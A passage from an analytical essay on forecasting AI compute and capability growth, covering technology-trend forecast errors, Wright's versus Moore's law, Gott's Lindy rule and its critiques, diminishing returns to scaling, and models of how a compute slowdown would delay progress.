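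For example, with K = 0.3, seven yearly changes and a five-year forecast, the variance is 0.09 × (5 + 25/7), or 0.77, and the standard error is its square root, 0.88. These are natural logarithms, so one standard error is a factor of e^0.88, or 2.4, in either direction. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within that range. For a ten-year forecast from the same data, the standard error is 1.48, a factor of 4.4.

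Both figures are too low for two reasons. A forecaster has to estimate K from the same few years, which multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 1.5 here. Autocorrelation at θ = 0.63 then increases the variance by about two-thirds. The table adds the sources of error one at a time. The last column is rough because the formula for autocorrelated shocks is only approximate for short series.

| Years ahead | Future shocks only | With slope error | With small-sample correction | With autocorrelation |
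|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0× | 2.4× | 2.9× | 4.0× |
| 10 | 2.6× | 4.4× | 6.1× | 11× |

A volatility of 0.3 is realistic for computing hardware. Farmer and Lafond measured 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, the most common type of computer memory. They also found that faster-improving technologies were more volatile. The price-performance of AI chips improved 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology improving at that rate would have a volatility of about 0.32.

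At 49% a year, price-performance would improve 7.3-fold in five years. An error of 2.4× either way gives a range of 3-fold to 18-fold, and an error of 4× gives 1.8-fold to 29-fold. The slower trend for all GPUs from 2006 to 2021, a doubling every two and a half years, would give a fourfold improvement, which is within both ranges. A few years of data are therefore not enough to tell whether the faster rate will last. Annual figures for 2023 to 2025 provide only two yearly changes, and the small-sample correction needs at least four.

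Training compute is a worse fit for the formula. It grows 5× a year, while the cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies, fell by a factor of 2.3 a year. Training compute has also grown mainly because developers multiplied their budgets, whereas a unit cost can keep falling without anyone spending more. Nobody has shown that errors in forecasting budgets grow in the same way as errors in forecasting costs.

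### Progress with time or with production

Farmer and Lafond's model makes progress depend on the calendar, a generalised form of Moore's law. An older rule makes it depend on production. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed in aircraft manufacturing that the cost per unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. In logarithms, Wright's law is:

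y = y₀ + ω × x

y is the logarithm of unit cost, x is the logarithm of cumulative production, and ω is a negative number that sets the speed of learning. Each doubling of production multiplies cost by 2^ω. For solar panels ω is about −0.38, so each doubling cuts the cost by 23%. For transistors it is −0.85, and each doubling cuts the cost by 44%.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two laws on 51 of the same technologies, again by forecasting from past dates. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though they gave it a large advantage by supplying the actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction.

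Data of this kind can hardly show whether Wright's law or Moore's law is right, because production of most of these goods grew exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by r every year, then under Wright's law the logarithm of cost changes by ω × r every year, which is the steady exponential decline that Moore's law describes. For transistors, r was 0.58 and ω was −0.85, so Wright's law predicts that the logarithm of cost changes by −0.49 a year. The measured drift was −0.50. Cumulative production is also smoother than yearly production, because one bad year barely changes a total built up over decades.

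Moore's law and Wright's law make different predictions once production departs from its trend. Suppose cumulative production of AI computing capacity has been growing 2.5× a year while performance per dollar has improved 49% a year. Growth of 2.5× a year is 1.32 doublings a year, so under Wright's law each doubling of cumulative production brings a 35% improvement in performance per dollar. If spending then stops growing, performance per dollar still rises ninefold over the next 5.5 years under Moore's law. Under Wright's law, a ninefold rise takes 7.3 doublings of cumulative production, and constant spending would buy only about 3.4 in that time, so performance per dollar would rise less than threefold.

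Supply-side forecasts usually assume that price-performance improves at a fixed rate, however much developers spend. If the improvement instead comes from cumulative production, as in Wright's law, a slowdown in spending would reduce growth in compute both because developers would buy less and because the compute each dollar buys would increase more slowly. A spending boom would have the opposite effect, and the current boom would explain some of today's fast improvement.

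Lafond and colleagues stress that it is still unsettled whether growing production lowers costs. Falling costs may cause production to grow, because cheaper products attract more buyers, and research, larger factories or cheaper materials may lower costs independently of production. The paper also cites work on technologies that improved substantially with little growth in production, or that kept getting cheaper at an exponential rate although experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

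Progress in chips plausibly depends on sales. Each doubling of density has required more researchers than the last, and chip makers pay for research and new factories largely out of their sales. A forecast that holds spending flat and price-performance growth at 49% therefore assumes that flat spending would not slow progress. Past data cannot test this assumption, because spending on computing has rarely been flat for long.

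### Predicting a trend's future from its age

All of these methods need a record of yearly changes. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that needs only the date when something began. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a 2000 critique by the physicist Carlton Caves, recounts that Gott thought of the rule in 1969 while looking at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no reason to think he was visiting at a special moment, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life. In that case it would last at least another two years and eight months, a third of its age, and at most another 24 years, three times its age. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit, within that range.

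Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, applied the same reasoning to the survival of the human species. He took the principle from astronomy, where Gott notes that there are few special places and many ordinary ones, so an observer is probably in an ordinary one. If the moment of observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in a thing's lifetime, then:

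chance of lasting at least k times its present age again = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the additional time divided by the trend's current age. A six-year-old trend has a 1/2 chance of lasting at least six more years (k = 1) and a 1/3 chance of lasting at least twelve more (k = 2).

The same rule is known as Lindy's law, after a New York delicatessen where comedians speculated about how long each other's careers would last. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot gave it the name in 1982.

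Three trends described in this field began in different years, and the table applies the rule to each of them in late 2026.

| Trend | Age | Even chance of lasting until | Ends within 2 years | Lasts 5 more years | Lasts 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, from 2020 | 6 years | 2032 | 25% | 55% | 38% |
| Training compute of notable AI models, from 2010 | 16 years | 2042 | 11% | 76% | 62% |
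| Components per chip, from 1965 | 61 years | 2087 | 3% | 92% | 86% |

Under the rule, the growth of computing is almost certain to last until 2031 if it is dated from Moore's article, but has little better than an even chance of doing so if it is dated from the first large language models. The difference comes entirely from the choice of starting date, which the rule doesn't determine.

An estimate that counts from the last change in a trend depends on what analysts treat as a change. The doubling time in Moore's law lengthened in 1975, so a strict count would start there and move the date to which the law has an even chance of lasting from 2087 to 2077. Epoch AI found no change since 2010 in the growth rate of training compute across all notable models, but did find one around 2018 among the ten largest. The same database therefore gives the trend an age of either 16 or 8 years, and a 76%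 or 62% chance of lasting another five.

### Alexander's case for the rule

Scott Alexander defends the rule in Astral Codex Ten as a default for people who don't understand what drives a trend. His example is a visitor who knows nothing about geysers except when this one last erupted. If that was 100,000 years ago, the visitor shouldn't expect an eruption in the next hour, but if it was ten minutes ago, another one soon is quite likely. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%, which is the figure Gott's rule gives (1 − 7/9).

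Alexander uses the rule mainly to argue that someone who says AI progress is about to level off should either present a model of its causes or explain why the default doesn't apply. This is a fair demand of a forecaster who has only fitted an S-curve with its midpoint near the present. But the default is also weak support for expecting growth to continue for decades, since it gives a seven-year-old trend only a 26% chance of lasting another 20 years.

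Even the 22% depends on whether the rule describes the median or the average remaining life. Alexander first says that a trend will continue "on average" for as long as it already has, and later calls this the median prediction. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that these are incompatible. Both versions imply a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of surviving to age t falls as a power of t. If the median remaining life always equals the present age, the chance falls as 1/t and the average remaining life is infinite. If the average equals the present age, the chance falls as 1/t², and a seven-year-old trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years (1 − (7/9)²).

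### Where the distribution comes from

A trend's age does not necessarily help predict how much longer it will last. If a trend has a known 10% chance of ending each year, its expected remaining life is the same whether it has lasted six years or sixty. Ord shows that the rule can still follow if the yearly risk is constant but unknown. Long survival is evidence that the risk was low all along, so an observer's estimate of the risk falls as the trend ages, even though the risk itself stays the same. If every rate between zero and some maximum seemed equally likely at first, then after a while the overall chance of surviving to age t falls approximately as 1/t. A trend of age t therefore reaches age (1 + k) × t with a probability of approximately 1/(1 + k), which is Gott's rule.

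This gives the rule a better foundation than the idea of an ordinary moment, and shows when it fails. The effect still holds if the risk rises in proportion to some power of age. It fades if the risk is certain to exceed some minimum, and disappears if the risk grows exponentially. Ord suggests that this is why the effect doesn't apply to people, whose risk of death rises exponentially in later life.

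The Lindy effect, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to last, may not hold for growth trends. Books are the standard example of the effect, but keeping a book in print takes about the same effort each year, while keeping training compute on its trend takes five times as much computation as the year before and about 3.5 times as much money. These demands on a finite supply of money, chips and power grow exponentially, so the risk that the trend fails may also grow exponentially, as a person's risk of death does with age.

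In a follow-up paper, Caves (2008) makes a more basic objection by showing that Gott's reasoning is correct only for something whose age is unknown. In a large group of things picked at random moments, half will be in the first half of their lives. But once the observer knows the age of a particular thing, the forecast depends entirely on how long such things usually last. Gott's rule then follows only if the probability of a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T², an assumption suited to something with no identifiable time scale.

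Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his physics department. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. By 2008 all six had died without doubling their age.

In *Space Longevity*, Gott tests his rule on 313 world leaders who were in power on the day his 1993 article appeared. The rule gave each a 95% chance of remaining in power for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as they already had. With one case still undecided, it had been right for 94.55% of them. This is close to the predicted 95%, but it doesn't answer the objection, because Gott chose the leaders by date, regardless of how long each had served. Caves agrees that the rule works for a group chosen this way.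 Trends in computing aren't chosen this way, because people discuss a trend's future only after it has lasted long enough to impress them. No one has compiled the lifetimes of a representative set of exponential trends to show whether they follow the 1/T² distribution.

The rule's 95% ranges also include impossible outcomes. For the training-compute trend that began in 2020, the range runs from two more months to 234 more years, with a 2.5% chance that the trend lasts even longer. Growth of 5× a year for 234 years would multiply compute by about 10¹⁶³.

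### Using known causes

Alexander agrees that understanding a process gives a better forecast than knowing its age. Caves recommends using any time scale the forecaster can identify, along with current information about what is being forecast. Much of the process that produces compute is well understood. For example, data centres already under construction should keep adding capacity until 2028. This makes a sudden end to growth within two years less likely than the 25% that Gott's rule gives for the trend since 2020, although a financial crisis or a war could still stop projects midway.

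Gott's rule gives the training-compute trend since 2010 a 76% chance of lasting until late 2031. But at present growth rates, a single run of today's length would need every AI chip in the world by around the start of 2031. For the trend to last, the supply of chips would have to grow much faster than it does now, or developers would have to train each model for much longer. The trend's 16-year history is no evidence that either will happen, because for most of that time a frontier run used only a small share of the world's chips.

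Price-performance has no comparable deadline in the next few years, so past forecasts are more useful here. A forecaster can extend its trend for five years with an error of perhaps a factor of four either way. But physical limits and the end of Dennard scaling show that forecasters still need to check this range against the technology, because the formula averages over many technologies and does not account for an obstacle specific to one of them.

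## Whether slower growth in compute means slower progress in AI

Training compute will probably grow more slowly once developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. But its growth rate alone does not show how fast AI is improving or how much improvement is left, because both also depend on what each addition of compute achieves and how much progress comes from other sources.

People who say AI is levelling off may mean that compute has stopped growing, that extra compute brings smaller gains than it used to, or that models have reached the maximum score on a benchmark (a standard test). Any of these can be true without the others. AI can keep improving on a fixed amount of compute if researchers find more efficient methods. Progress can stay steady despite shrinking gains if developers add more compute every year. And models that have reached a benchmark's maximum score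 can keep improving in ways it doesn't measure.

A benchmark has a known ceiling, because no score can exceed 100%. Its scores can therefore follow an S-curve even when the underlying ability rises steadily. Suppose that a model of ability C, on a benchmark of difficulty D, scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2 × (C − D)))

If D is 140 and ability rises 14 points a year from 126, the yearly scores are 6%, 50%, 94% and 99.6%. The scores level off even though ability rises by the same amount every year.

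### The scaling paradox

Extra compute has brought diminishing gains for as long as researchers have measured its effect. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord points to a chart that OpenAI released with its o1 model. It shows accuracy on a difficult school mathematics competition rising in a straight line as compute increases. But the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy takes the same multiple of compute:

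performance = a + b × log₁₀ C

If performance rises by a fixed amount b with each tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows by a factor g each year, then performance rises by b × log₁₀ g each year. Exponential growth in compute therefore produces linear growth in performance. If g fell from 5 to 2.5, the yearly gain would fall by 43%, but performance would still grow linearly.

Ord finds a similar pattern in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In OpenAI's results from 2020, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the compute needed rises with the 20th power of accuracy. Compute that grows 5× a year takes 8.6 years to grow a millionfold. Accuracy would double in that time, which is a rise of only about 8% a year.

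AI progress looks impressive over time but poor for the resources used. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute to train as the model before. Both were visibly better than their predecessors, but in most fields people would expect that from 70 times the resources. Ord argues that better algorithms don't change this, because even if they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, the next improvement still takes the same multiple of compute.

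The returns may be better in practice than the 20th power suggests, because users don't pay for lower loss itself. A small reduction in loss can make the difference between a program that works and one that doesn't. Ord accepts that the economic value of AI may grow much faster than technical measures of its quality, in which case revenue could pay for the next increase in compute. His argument still implies that slower growth in compute should slow progress unless something else makes up for it.

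### A straight line on the Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score for general capability. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Between o1-mini that month and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the highest score rose by 26 points. Over the same 21 months, training compute would have grown about 16-fold if it followed its trend of 5× a year.

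This looks like Ord's pattern of exponential input and linear output, but the straight line depends on the choice of scale. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Replacing every score s with 2^(s/10) would keep the models in the same order but make progress exponential, doubling every 8.6 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* makes the opposite change to METR's time horizons, taking their logarithms so that progress would be roughly linear. The same progress can therefore appear as a line or an exponential, and neither shape shows how close AI is to any limit.

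A sudden change in the rate of progress is more informative than a gradual one, because a smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve but can't create or remove a sharp corner. The best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. When reasoning models arrived, the top score jumped by about 5 points and then began to rise more than twice as fast. The exact difference depends partly on how Epoch AI classified the models, which it did by hand, counting every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

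Training compute kept growing at about 5× a year, so faster growth in it does not explain the change. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although it probably used less training compute. However, reasoning models use more compute to answer each question, and figures for training compute do not include this. In their sigmoid model, Ge and colleagues also treat reasoning as a separate source of progress.

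### If capability follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how much a slowdown in compute would delay progress if better algorithms also depend on compute. They start with METR's time horizon, Y:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and F is a function that converts the two into a time horizon. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, so researchers call A × C "effective compute". Algorithms improve through experiments, according to a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

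dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The positive constant λ measures how much experiments contribute, and the positive constant β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows exponentially, this ratio settles at a constant value, usually within months at today's rates. For the ratio to stay constant, β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of E:

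growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

"Growth" here means the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate, then:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

ε is the percentage rise in the time horizon when effective compute rises by 1%. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so in this model ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 14.

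The paper estimates ε at 0.454 and λ/β at 0.95, so the time horizon's growth rate is 0.89 times that of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the formula gives a doubling time of 6.8 months for the time horizon, close to the seven months METR originally measured.

Whitfill and colleagues then tested whether ε is constant. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, because the models within each family differ in compute but hardly in their algorithms. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, but also measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. If ε is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope for both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families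 and benchmarks, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, regardless of size. Correcting for this raised the share to 95%. The researchers consider the result consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two model families and some flattening remained.

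The Capabilities Index allows a rough estimate of how much compute contributes by itself. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest and was trained on a similar amount of text, so it used about 50 times as much training compute. It scores 14 points higher. If compute grows 5× a year, a 50-fold increase takes 2.4 years, so compute alone would add between five and six points a year, well under half the current rate. The estimate is imprecise because Epoch AI's 90% interval for the smallest model's score runs from 104 to 121, and because larger models might have gained more if Meta had trained them on more text.

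### A seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. They assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that compute per dollar would improve as fast as it did between 2018 and 2025. On these assumptions, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

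AI would then complete tasks that take a person a month, with a 50% success rate, in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate on the same tasks would come seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because the time horizon at that success rate is shorter, so more doublings remain when compute slows:

delay = doublings remaining × (new doubling time − old doubling time)

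If the doubling time rose from 7 months to 14, each remaining doubling would take 7 months longer, so 12 doublings would take 7 years longer.

Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. When the researchers allowed ε to fall as compute increased, which fitted their data slightly better, the delay for one-week tasks at a 50% success rate rose from two years to seven.

The argument is weakest where it infers cause from past trends. Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially, but so did spending and the number of researchers, so the trends alone cannot show which of these drives progress. Economists have the same difficulty distinguishing Wright's law from Moore's law. The test on Llama and Qwen avoids this problem when measuring how compute affects a model with fixed algorithms. However, it does not measure whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, and much of the predicted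 delay depends on that.

Reasoning models sped up the rise in the top score on Epoch AI's index without a matching change in training compute. This also fits poorly with the theory that capability grows in proportion to compute. Another new method could speed up progress again.

In their model, Whitfill and colleagues also assume that progress does not become self-sustaining through software alone. If it did, AI systems would improve the algorithms, the better algorithms would make AI systems better at research, and progress would continue or speed up without more chips. They say their forecast applies only until such a process begins.

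### How fast algorithms improve

The same paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5× a year. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3× a year, which requires effective compute to grow nearly 14× a year if ε is 0.454. Training compute accounts for roughly a factor of four, which leaves a factor of 3.5 for algorithms. The paper's 95% interval runs from 1.9× to 37× a year, so the compute needed for a given result could halve anywhere from about once a year to once every ten weeks. Ord uses an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3× a year.

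In April 2026, Google's Gemma 4, a small model with 31 billion parameters, scored 142 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as o1, the record holder in December 2024. Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to keep catching up quickly with today's frontier. But developers often train small models on the output of large ones, so some of the small models' efficiency depends on earlier large training runs.

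The table shows how much the index's rise depends on whether algorithms would keep improving if growth in compute slowed. It assumes that the index rises in proportion to the growth of effective compute and that algorithms now improve 3× a year. The figures are in index points per year.

| Growth of training compute | Algorithms keep improving 3× a year | Algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute |
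|---|---|---|
| 5× a year, the current trend | 14 | 14 |
| 2.5× a year, in line with chip sales | 10 | 8 |
| 1.5× a year, with flat spending | 8 | 3.5 |
| None | 6 | 0 |

If algorithms improve independently of compute, progress falls by less than half even when spending stops growing. If they don't, it falls by three-quarters.

### Experiments and researchers

Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes compute as essential both for training and for the experiments that lead to further progress. Experiments probably use much more compute than the final training runs. In part of their analysis, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of a developer's research compute. On that assumption, a developer short of chips could make its training runs up to ten times as large without buying more, which is equivalent to 17 months of growth at 5× a year. But a tenfold increase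 would leave no compute for experiments.

Experiments also need people to design them. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the model:

research input = E^(1−α) × L^α

L is the amount of human labour, and α is its weight relative to compute. Ho and Whitfill earlier put α at 0.67 for OpenAI, which gives labour twice the weight of compute. Even so, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model, because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6× a year and labour therefore accounts for a small part of the growth.

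A newer survey suggests that compute may matter more than this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If the two losses would do equal damage, then 0.7^(1−α) = 0.6^α, and α is about 0.41. This is a rough calculation from researchers' opinions, but it gives more weight to compute than to labour.

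The formula also gives the condition under which progress would speed up without more chips. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that a fixed set of chips can run twice as many of them whenever algorithmic efficiency doubles. L then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(αλ−β), so growth speeds up only if α × λ/β is greater than 1. With the paper's figures the product is 0.64, so progress would continue on fixed compute but gradually slow. With the survey's value of α, the product is 0.39.

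These figures are evidence against self-sustaining progress but don't rule it out. They come from past research by humans, and the calculation accounts for more AI researchers but not better ones. AI systems may also find ways to learn more from each experiment, which would reduce the need for compute.

### More work from the same operations

Counts of operations can also understate what new chips achieve, because the work of AI agents depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on operations per second. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity for inference, which means running a trained model, grew 4.6× in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (with a 90% interval of 4.2× to 5.1×), while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6×. The simulated requests behind the estimate each include 262,000 tokens of stored text and about 1,000 new ones,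 according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which provided about 73% of this inference capacity but only half of the 8-bit capacity. Epoch AI calculates that one GB300 can do eight times as much agentic work as an H200. In a test with the open model Kimi K3, however, the GB300 reached only about half its calculated speed.

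Extra inference capacity can support faster progress in AI, because reasoning models often do better when they use more compute per answer. Training these models also uses inference, because developers have them attempt many problems. Slower growth in raw operations per second might therefore affect progress less than it seems.

But the gap between the two growth rates will probably narrow. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, should have about 2.2 times the inference capacity per chip of the GB300, whereas the previous generational step multiplied capacity by eight. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If the capacity sold each quarter keeps growing at that rate, the total stock will grow more slowly, falling from 4.6× a year towards 3.3×.

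### Outcomes to 2030

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats a wide range of outcomes as plausible by 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short. It could continue at about its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

The case for a speed-up rests partly on how much research AI systems can already do. For research tasks that take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that the share its agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Results ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run models. These are the company's own measurements, and it says humans remain central to the research.

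The latest score on Epoch AI's index is also high, a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Extrapolating the earlier trend for reasoning models gave about 168 for that week, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, so the score is at the top of the expected range. Epoch AI cautions that this is a single data point, and it had just changed its scoring method, which moved scores by about one point on average.

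None of these results shows what would happen if compute growth slowed, because developers' compute has kept growing rapidly. The first real test would come around 2028, based on the spending projections that Whitfill and colleagues used.
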